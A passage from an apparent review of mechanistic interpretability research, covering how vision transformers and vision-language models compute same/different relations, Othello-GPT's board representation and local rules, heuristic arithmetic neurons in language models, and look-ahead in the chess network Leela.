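| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | 0 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

#### From attention within objects to attention between them

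Each object covers four patches in most of these networks, so a patch can attend to its own object or to patches outside it. Lepori and colleagues measured both kinds of attention for every head. In CLIP, attention within objects peaks at layer 3 (counting from 0). Attention to the other object in the pair peaks at layer 6 in the discrimination task and at layer 5 in the harder task. In the harder task, attention between the two pairs peaks next. After these peaks, the object patches attend mostly to blank background patches, which the network may be using for storage.

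Lepori and colleagues call the two halves of this process the **perceptual stage** and the **relational stage**. DINOv2 has similar stages, and the network trained on ImageNet labels has less distinct ones. DINO and MAE mix the two kinds of attention throughout, and the network without pretraining has almost no heads that attend within an object.

These patterns show where information can flow, but not what the network does with it. DINOv2 still goes through both stages on the realistic scenes but scores no better than chance. MAE scored 98.0% on the discrimination task without clear stages, so the stages aren't necessary for a high score either.

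### Three interventions

#### Swapping one object's colour or shape

Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the part of an object's activations that holds its colour and the part that holds its shape. Suppose an image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, so the answer is "different". The researchers copy the colour part from a brown object in another image into the orange cross. If the network compares the stored colours, it should now answer "same". The answer for the other image is also "different", so copying that answer could not produce the change.

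The swap worked in the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, for both colour and shape, and less well in the other networks. Copying from the wrong object in the other image did not work. CLIP and DINOv2 therefore store colour and shape separately, and their answer depends on whether the stored values match. From layer 5 on, the swap did no better than chance, presumably because the network had already used the values.

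#### Inserting colours that no object has

The researchers next replaced the colour or shape part of both objects with new vectors. Inserting the same vector twice should make the network answer "same", and inserting two different vectors should make it answer "different". They made the vectors in four ways:

- adding the vectors of two real objects, which worked best
- averaging the vectors of two real objects, which worked fairly well
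- drawing each number separately from its usual range of values, which had limited success
- drawing each number from a standard normal distribution, which never worked

All the methods did best at layers 2 and 3, near the end of the perceptual stage. The success with sums and averages is good evidence that the network has no stored list of matching objects, since no training image contained these colours or shapes.

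The failures are harder to interpret, because a random vector may put the network in a state that no image could produce. The random vectors were also identical across an object's four patches, whereas sums and averages kept the differences between patches. This probably isn't the main reason for the failures, because a version of CLIP with one patch per object gave broadly similar results.

#### Flipping an intermediate judgement

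In the harder task, a network that takes the direct route must first classify each pair as "same" or "different". Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict this label. They then added the probe's direction for "different" to the activations of a matching pair, or its direction for "same" to those of a pair that differed. If the network uses this classification, its final answer should flip.

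At layer 5 of CLIP, the answer flipped reliably. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect, so disturbance alone did not cause the flips. A single direction worked for pairs of all shapes and colours. This fits the direct route and is hard to explain if the network only counts distinct objects.

In later layers, the probe could still read the judgement almost perfectly, but adding the direction no longer reliably changed the answer. By then, the network had probably passed the result on and stopped using the trace that remained.

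The intervention also worked on DINOv2, but much less well on DINO, MAE and the network trained on ImageNet labels. MAE's 93.4% on this task therefore doesn't imply that it has a general representation of "same". It may compare pairs in a way that depends on what the objects look like, or store the judgement in a form that a single direction can't change.

### Building the stages into a network

Networks that stored colour and shape more separately also did better on new combinations of the two. This is only a correlation among six networks, so Lepori and colleagues tried to induce the stages in networks with no earlier training. They trained these networks on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, and added one or both of two terms to the loss.

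The disentanglement loss pushes the network to store shape in one half of its activations at layer 3 and colour in the other half. The pipeline loss rewards some heads for attending within an object in layers 3 to 5 and to the other object in layers 6 and 7. In the harder task, it also rewards attention between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

| Task | Added loss | Training images | New images, familiar combinations | New combinations |
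|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | None | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Two objects | Disentanglement | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Two objects | Pipeline | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Two pairs | None | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Two pairs | Disentanglement | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Two pairs | Pipeline | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Two pairs | Both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either loss was enough for the discrimination task, but the harder task needed both. With the pipeline loss alone, the network improved somewhat on its training images but stayed at chance on new ones, so it was only memorising. Even with both losses, accuracy fell to 77.4% on new combinations.

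A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives 91.4% instead of 94.1% for the network with both losses. Accuracy on the harder task fell to chance without the part of the pipeline loss that rewards comparing the two members of a pair, but was still 87.7% without the part that rewards attending within objects.

Unlike the attention patterns, this experiment shows that the stages help a network that learns from only a few thousand images.

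### How abstract is "somewhat abstract"?

Lepori and colleagues describe CLIP's comparison as "somewhat abstract", meaning that it doesn't rely on memorised objects and that the directions for "same" and "different" stay constant while the objects' appearance varies. The invariance definition is stricter, since it requires the answer to stay the same under every renaming of the objects.

CLIP generalises fairly well on actual images. The version with one patch per object scored 95.8% on pairs with entirely new shapes and colours, and 90.5% on the harder task. The computation still works when the network's internal representations of familiar colours and shapes are replaced with mixtures of them, but not when they are replaced with arbitrary vectors. CLIP therefore computes "same" over a wide but limited range of objects. For most purposes, generalising across possible images matters more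 than generalising across possible vectors.

### Objects against patterns in vision-language models

More recent work examines vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) adapted a test that psychologists use with children. The model receives two sample pictures that share a made-up name, for example a row of blue circles and a row of red triangles, both in the order small, large, small. It must then choose which of two more pictures has that name. One repeats the pattern with green squares, and the other reuses the circles and triangles but breaks the pattern.

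Matching objects and matching the pattern therefore always lead to different choices. Neither choice is strictly wrong, because nothing says what the name refers to, so Minegishi and colleagues report how often a model chooses the pattern. These are some of their results for models from 2025 and early 2026:

| Model | Pattern chosen, direct answer | Pattern chosen, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
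| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |

Minegishi and colleagues' pictures contained an unintended cue. The samples and the picture with the right pattern each had a single shape, while the other picture mixed shapes. When they removed this difference and retested six models, the results changed by less than 2 percentage points.

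A model could also score 100% by always choosing the picture with unfamiliar objects. That rule would work just as well in another version of the test, where the samples share only the number of objects. But GPT-5.4 fell to 82.5% on that version and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 93.0%, so they probably don't use the rule.

Smaller models can depend on details that don't affect the relation. Slightly varying the objects' sizes, without turning any small object into a medium one, reduced Gemma-4-E4B's preference for the pattern from 78% to 69%.

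#### Competing for the answer

Minegishi and colleagues also compared the activations for the four pictures. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-9B, the samples' activations were most similar to those for the picture with the same objects. From about 30% of the way through the network, they were more similar to those for the picture with the same pattern. This switch did not occur in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which did no better than chance.

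They conclude that an early object circuit competes with a late relational circuit. The early similarity is weak evidence for this, because pictures of the same objects would produce similar early activations in almost any network. Lepori and colleagues instead describe the early stage as supplying the relational stage with the objects to compare.

Activation patching gives better evidence of competition. For Gemma-4-26B, the researchers ran each trial twice with the two options in opposite order and copied one head's output at a time between the runs. Most heads had little effect. Patching a head in layer 28 of this 30-layer network lowered the log odds of choosing the pattern by 1.02, and patching one in layer 12 raised them. Setting the three heads that most favoured the pattern to zero reduced direct answers from 100% to 50%, which is chance level.

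But reversing the options also changes which letter, A or B, stands for the pattern. A head that merely carries the chosen letter to the output would pass the patching test, and removing it could also leave the model guessing. This is a real possibility because layer 28 is so close to the output. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it chose the pattern every time even without the three heads, perhaps because it could read the conclusion from its own text.

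Removing the three heads also lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, more than removing three random heads did. The answers to these puzzles are grids, so the heads must do more than carry a letter. However, the random selection excluded the most influential heads, so the three may simply matter for many tasks. A fairer comparison would be to remove other heads that are equally influential.

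*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) derives vectors that represent relations between objects. Inserting them changes how a model handles a relation, and they also help it solve analogies involving relations that were not used to make the vectors. To show that a vector represents the relation itself, researchers would need it to work on pictures whose objects suggest a different relation.

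## Many local rules: Othello and arithmetic

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another of the player's discs, along a row, column or diagonal. All the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes. Whether a move is legal depends on the relation between squares. Black can play on a1 if White has discs on b1 and c1 and Black has one on d1, but this line doesn't allow the move if d1 is empty.

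In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square played in a game of Othello from a list of the squares played so far. The input doesn't show the board or which squares are neighbours. To follow the rules, the network would have to work out from the list which discs have changed colour, and then find the lines that a new disc would complete.

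The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games made illegal choices 5.17% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained the network again. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

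This is a lenient test, because most positions have several legal moves and the network needs to find only one.

### The board inside the network

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Small nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

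Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work if they are trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of its colour. These probes reach 99.6% accuracy. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. Even if a linear probe can read both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, it can't combine them into a colour, for the same reason that no sum of separate scores can determine whether two letters match.

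The input reveals who placed each disc, and many discs never change colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a classifier can predict the board from the placements alone, without working out any colour changes. The classifier labelled squares as "mine", "yours" or empty with 81% accuracy. A linear probe on Othello-GPT reached 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between 81% and perfect accuracy, so the network must have computed most of the colour changes. The old linear probe for black and white reached only 74.5%, less than the 80% that placements alone give for that task.

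To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until their probe's output changed for one square. They then took the network's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted how many illegal moves these included and how many legal moves they left out. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. They also found a direction for discs that the last move had flipped, and subtracted it.

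| Change to the stored board | Study | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc changes colour, board can occur | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Disc changes colour, board can't occur | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Disc changes colour | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc disappears | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| "Just flipped" removed | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 |

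The stored board therefore affects the output in nearly the way the rules of Othello require. The result for impossible boards is especially useful because no sequence of moves leads to them, so the network can't have learned their legal moves from examples. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report that all of them learned similar features of the board.

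The network may not rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found positions where they could read the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. These positions became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Editing the board representation in the second half of the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may approximate the set of legal moves in its early layers and use the board to correct it later.

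### Rules for particular squares

These experiments do not show how the network computes the board from the moves, or the legal moves from the board. An interim report from 2024 proposed that it does both with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each concern a small part of the board.

One early rule, roughly, marks b4, c4 and d4 as the opponent's if a4 was just played and b4 and c4 are occupied. This is often right, but the rule also fires when b4 or c4 is "mine". The network's stored board is then wrong for a few layers, until later layers correct it.

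The later layers contain rules for legal moves. For a corner square, a line can run in three directions and trap between one and six discs, which makes 18 patterns that allow a move there. Over the whole board there are 1,036 such patterns. The researchers compared each pattern with the neurons that respond to patterns allowing one particular move. They scored each match by F1, which combines precision (how often a relevant pattern is present when the neuron is active) and recall (how often the neuron is active when the pattern is present):

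F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Neurons in layers 4 to 6 matched 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 above 0.99, which requires precision and recall both above 98%. With a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to neurons for a single move, the figure was 90.6%.

The researchers then removed these neurons one at a time. In layers 3 to 6, the effect was small but specific: removing a neuron lowered the probability of its own move by 1.5% on average and changed that of other squares by 0.03%. In the last layer, removing such a neuron raised the probability of its move by 15%, so those neurons normally lower it. The researchers suggest that this evens out the probabilities, since all legal moves were equally likely in training.

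"Heuristic" fits the early rules much better than the late ones. The rule about a4 can be wrong. By contrast, a1 is always a legal move when it is empty, b1 and c1 hold opposing discs, and d1 holds one's own. A neuron that fires on this arrangement computes the relation itself, but only for one line. The report also didn't rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside these rules, and it presented the bag of heuristics as a best guess.

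Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Each tree allowed only four questions in a row, which is enough to check a line that traps two discs but not always a longer one, so some of the remaining neurons may follow rules too.

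They also tested whether removing one rule damages others. For each square, they chose two different patterns that make it a legal move, such as one on a diagonal and one on a row. They removed the neurons for one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern applied with positions where only the other did. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with the removed pattern and in 0.76% of the others. The rules are partly independent, even when they concern the same move. But in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so other components must also support it.

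Some of those components may work differently. Singh and colleagues cite Maar's (2025) work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board. Their own trees weren't designed to find such circuits.

### Arithmetic in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar arrangement in four language models, including Llama3-8B. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token, or unit of text. Patching activations between problems showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough for most of the performance.

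To find out what a neuron does, the researchers recorded its activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when it is even. The researchers listed such types by hand, then assigned a neuron to a type if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems the type should cover. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. Because the threshold was a 60% overlap, the activations of a neuron assigned to a type can still depart from the type's rule fairly often.

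Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems to which the type applied. Accuracy fell less on other problems. Removing neurons from several types that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from types that didn't apply. In the language model Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

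On average, more of these neurons applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. So the model's errors don't seem to come from a shortage of rules.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. But several rough rules can together determine an exact answer. If a result is between 150 and 180 and ends in 8, it must be 158, 168 or 178. If it also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 158. A network that applied enough rules of this kind to every problem would be doing exact arithmetic. Whether a difference falls between 150 and 180 depends on both numbers, so the range rule isn't a superficial cue. A neuron can detect that a difference exceeds 150 by adding one score for each number, just as a network can compute "greater than".

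Other researchers have found parts of such a system. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on addition use periodic features, which repeat at regular intervals as last digits do. Nikankin and colleagues cite this result and regard the features as one part of a larger mixture. They also cite work on small networks that learned a recognisable algorithm when trained only on modular addition, in which totals wrap round like hours on a clock. So training can produce a compact method for arithmetic, at least when a network is trained on nothing else.

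Nikankin and colleagues studied models from 2021 to 2024 that answer immediately. They warn that their conclusions might not apply to models that read numbers digit by digit. Such models, or models that write out their working, could use the method taught in schools.

### Are many separate checks an algorithm?

One view is that many local checks do not make an algorithm. A program for Othello would use one routine to follow a line from any square in any direction, whereas Othello-GPT has different neurons for different squares. It could learn the rule for one diagonal but not for its mirror image, and damage to one rule leaves most of the others working. In this respect, the model resembles the lookup table for the four-symbol task, whose entries are independent.

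The opposing view is that any fast parallel computation looks like many local rules from the inside. When we add two binary numbers by hand, we carry ones from right to left, one column at a time, but a circuit can find all the carries at once. There is a carry into a column exactly when some column further right contains two ones and every column in between contains at least one. The circuit checks each such pair of columns separately, which takes 528 checks for 32-digit numbers. It adds perfectly, yet someone who examined its parts one by one would find rules like "column 7 has two ones, and columns 8 to 11 have at least one each". Removing one of these rules would cause small, specific errors.

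Othello-GPT's limited depth favors parallel computation. Updating the board after every move would take up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It can't reuse the finished board from the previous move, because that board exists only in the later layers, which the early layers for the next move can't access. The early layers have to work with incomplete estimates instead. Rules that are sometimes wrong and need later correction may be close to the best that a network of this shape can do.

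On this view, the test is whether a short description generates all the rules. Computer scientists apply a similar test to circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every size requires a family of circuits, one for each size. The family is called uniform if a single program can produce every circuit in it. Without that requirement, each circuit could store the answers for its size.

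The rules for legal moves fit this description well. One rule covers all 1,036 patterns: a straight line runs in any direction from an empty square, over one or more opposing discs, to one of your own. The patterns are also far more general than the entries in a table, because a pattern that traps one disc involves three squares and applies whatever is on the other 61. The early rules are harder to classify. The rule about a4 could be one instance of a general method for guessing which discs have changed colour, or one of thousands of unrelated regularities, and finding a few such rules isn't enough to tell which.

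But even though we can describe the rules briefly, the network may have learned each one separately from examples. If so, it should apply rare rules less reliably than common ones, whereas a single routine would handle both equally well.

### Errors and rare positions

In 1,000 random games, Garg found that Othello-GPT's top choice was illegal in 34 of 58,992 positions, or 0.06%. After a pass, the error rate rose to 1.33%. The input doesn't mark passes, so the network has to infer from the board that a player had no legal move. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to every second move, which separates "my" moves from "yours" as long as neither player passes. Nobody has shown that these heads cause the errors, but if they do, the network is relying on a cue that nearly always matches the relation. Even after a pass, almost 99% of its choices were legal, so it must usually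 be able to compensate.

Other rare positions do not cause this problem. Li and colleagues' edits worked at least as well on boards that legal play cannot reach as on reachable ones, and the network also handled games from an opening absent from its training data.

A stricter test is whether the network treats two games as equivalent when they lead to the same board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show why checking only that the next move is legal is not enough. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. Any column is legal until it is full, so a program that chooses columns at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

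Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. For **compression**, they take two games that reach the same board and check whether every continuation the network accepts after one is also accepted after the other. For **distinction**, they take two different boards and look for continuations that are legal on only one of them. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. They also replace some of the network's moves with other legal ones, either chosen at random or the ones to which the network gave the lowest probability, and count how many games stay legal throughout.

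| Othello network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Legal games, 10% random replacements | Legal games, 10% least likely moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% | 1% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% | 99% |

The network trained on random games comes very close to the true structure of Othello. Researchers found the bag of heuristics in this same network, so a network can have many local rules and still behave almost exactly as the relation requires. The network trained on championship games has the same design but fails badly. Replacing 1% of its moves cut the share of fully legal games from 100% to 66%.

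The two networks differ in both the amount and the variety of their training data. Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues suggests that variety matters more. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan. A network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes scored 0.10 for compression and 0.20 for distinction recall. With 31 million routes that varied only slightly from the shortest, the scores were 0.05 and 0.24. Only the network trained on 91 million random journeys reached a recall of 1.00, and its compression score was still 0.50.

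All three networks produced legal turns almost every time, and linear probes could read the current junction from their activations with at least 91% accuracy. A network can therefore encode the current junction and still respond differently to two routes that lead there. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the turns at random, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 8% for the network trained on shortest routes, but stayed near 100% for the one trained on random journeys.

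### Do new tasks reveal the board?

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested what a network carries over to a new task. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained networks on a small number of labelled games. A network that relies on the board should then give the same label to any two games that lead to the same board, and often different labels to games that lead to different boards.

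A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game improved neither score.

The second score is less damaging than it looks, because a network that stores the board square by square would tend to give similar boards the same label, and here the labels of similar boards are unrelated. This doesn't explain the first score, since two games that reach the same board should get the same label. But the networks in this study were weaker than Othello-GPT, with only about 90% of their top choices legal, so the results don't contradict the compression score of 0.98.

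The study also suggests that such networks keep the information that determines the legal next moves instead of the full board. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, its drawings often contained mistakes but still had the same legal moves as the real board. All the networks were also more likely to confuse two boards that allowed the same next moves. Networks can make these mistakes because discs that don't affect the next move matter less in training.

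The same study includes a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly. When the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational forces, the formulas that best fitted its predictions did not resemble Newton's law, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The network seems to have learned rules for predicting orbits that don't transfer to predicting forces, even though the same physics underlies both.

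A network that scores well on random boards and replaced moves may still fail against an adversary that tries to make it fail. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested networks trained on game transcripts against adversaries that chose legal moves to provoke mistakes. For most of the networks, at least one adversary succeeded almost every time. Vafa and colleagues' test with the least likely moves was milder, because a network may handle an unlikely move well. A search for moves that make Othello-GPT fail, like the search that beat KataGo, would be a better test of whether its rules have gaps.

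## Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela normally combines its network with a search that tries out lines of play. But the network also plays well alone, choosing each move in a single run. A program that plays this way has reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

Two hypotheses could explain this. The network may recognise patterns on the current board, such as a knight that can attack two pieces at once, and favour the moves that usually go with them. Or it may represent moves it would make later and use them to choose its current move. Jenner and colleagues call this **look-ahead**, and distinguish it from search, which compares several lines of play. Leela's training doesn't settle the question, because the network learned to reproduce the choices of a search program and could do that either way.

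In one test position used by Jenner and colleagues, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a pawn must capture it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook's arrival on h4 when choosing the knight move.

### Using a weaker network to choose the inputs

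Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. Their first experiments on such puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, probably because familiar patterns were enough to solve many of them. They therefore brought in a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights to Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

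- The weaker network gave each of the player's moves in the best line a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The 10% limit removes puzzles that a small network can solve with simple patterns. The condition on the opponent's reply leaves one clear continuation to look for inside Leela. The remaining 22,500 puzzles are 2.5% of the original set.

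The weaker network also helped choose altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred legal variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept a variant only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weaker network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. It also dropped variants that greatly improved Leela's winning chances, because they often just made some other move extremely good. It then picked the remaining variant that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least. In the example, the change is on h6, between the rook's future square and the black king.

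The altered board is a conflict input that nobody had to design by hand. The cues a small network can detect still favour the knight move, but the combination no longer works. Copying activations from the altered board into a run on the original therefore mainly disturbs whatever allows Leela to outperform the weaker network. When the researchers instead took the activations from a random puzzle, many parts of Leela seemed important.

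This method helps rule out shallow heuristics, but not all heuristics. Comparing Leela with a weaker network only helps rule out patterns that a network of the weaker one's size can learn, and Leela has the capacity to learn far more complex ones.

### The square of a future move

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the best move. In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the largest effect came from patching the square where the first move's piece lands, because Leela's logit for the move depends directly on that square.

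Unexpectedly, the third move's target square became important in the middle layers. Patching it at layer 10 (counting from 0) lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. This is a demanding comparison because the square with the largest effect can differ from puzzle to puzzle. Leela's estimate of its winning chances changed similarly.

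The target square of the opponent's reply showed no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues don't know why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or disrupting the opponent's best reply may not make the first move worse.

### Attention between present and future squares

Information on h4 can affect the choice of the knight move only if it reaches a square that determines that move's logit, such as g6. Jenner and colleagues patched Leela's attention heads one at a time and found that head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that brings information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

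Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. In most puzzles, zeroing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, perhaps because Leela has other routes for the information or does not look ahead in those puzzles.

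Jenner and colleagues also tested the heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They suspected that these heads help work out what a piece could do after its future move. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked the information leaving the third move's target square, but only in heads that matched the piece due to land there. They left the link to that piece's starting square intact so that Leela could still represent the move itself.

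This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The piece has not yet reached the square, so the heads probably carry information about what it could do from there. A cue that depends only on where the pieces stand now would not explain why the type of piece matters.

### Reading the third move with a probe

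The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It gives each square *y* the score

score(y) = (Uh<sub>y</sub>) · (Vh<sub>1</sub>) + c

Here h<sub>y</sub> and h<sub>1</sub> are the activations on square *y* and on the first move's target square, U and V are matrices the probe learns, and c is a constant. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The formula compares two squares in the same way an attention head does.

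The probe's accuracy in predicting the third move peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. The probe multiplies activations from two squares, so it can detect some relations that a linear probe can't, but its low accuracy on the untrained copy shows that it needs Leela's training to predict the move reliably. A confounder could still contribute to the 92%, since Leela's activations might encode, for example, that h4 is a useful square for a rook without encoding a plan to move one there.

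In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the probing result would be hard to interpret alone, and that the interventions are more robust but less obviously about look-ahead. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoiled Leela's play, but so did random changes. The team had no result in which adding a direction made Leela switch to a move the team had chosen, which would have been better evidence that Leela uses the information the probe detects.

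### Which puzzles the results cover

Jenner and colleagues used an unusual selection of puzzles, keeping only those that Leela solves because they would not know which line to look for in the others. They didn't select puzzles for signs of look-ahead, so the selection can't easily explain the effects, but it limits how far the results apply. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Jenner's impression is that look-ahead mechanisms are much less common in random positions, where good ordinary decisions account for much of Leela's strength.

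Some of the selected puzzles showed no effect. Jenner told Filan that the team could explain many of these cases after inspecting them, but accepted that this might not convince others. Sandmann and colleagues found similar effects in puzzles that Leela solves in a middle layer but answers wrongly, so the effect does not require a correct final answer.

The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. Jenner and colleagues analysed the other 17% separately and found weaker but mostly similar effects, so the third move's square matters beyond sacrifices. The exception was head 12 in layer 12, where zeroing the single weight now did less damage than zeroing the other 4,095.

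### Patterns that span several moves

A reader commenting on an online post about the work objected that Leela might have learned patterns that cover a whole combination. In the reader's example, a network could learn that the knight move is promising when the black king is on h8, a white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check.

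Such a rule also depends on information about h4, so patching that square would disrupt it too. The reader concluded that the experiments can't distinguish the two hypotheses even in principle, because the two differ in how the network obtains the information. A network with general look-ahead would follow the moves and assess the resulting position, so it could handle a combination unlike any in its training data, while a network that relies on patterns would need to have learned that combination and its exceptions.

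Jenner replied that there is a continuum between the two. What a network learns about a rook giving mate on h4 might apply only to that square, to the whole file, to every rook mate, or even to a rook trapping a queen. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, and cited the attention heads as mechanisms it uses across many kinds of position.

This is a reasonable reading of the evidence. The same rook heads matter in puzzles where rooks land on different squares, which would be surprising if Leela had a separate rule for every combination. But patterns can also share parts, so a network might use general rook heads to check the conditions of thousands of combinations it has learned one by one.

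The reader proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. One type of mate would appear in the examples for choosing moves but not in those for predicting mates. If the network looks ahead, it should still predict these mates, because it can find the right moves and assess where they lead. Jenner expected that if the two tasks shared most of the network, it would predict a very narrow type of mate even without looking ahead, so the test would need to leave out a broad type.

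The 2024 experiments also don't show that Leela compares different lines. It might follow one promising line and choose some safe move if that line fails. Jenner described to Filan an unpublished test on a few puzzles with two first moves that each lead to mate. Disrupting one of them left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, but disrupting both lowered the estimate by more than the two separate effects combined. We would expect this if Leela's estimate depends on at least one of the two mates being available, but the team never ran the test on a larger set of puzzles.

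### Longer and branching lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used the same version of Leela to extend the experiments to lines of five and seven moves. In a seven-move line, the player makes four moves and the opponent three. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. In set 112, for example, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere.

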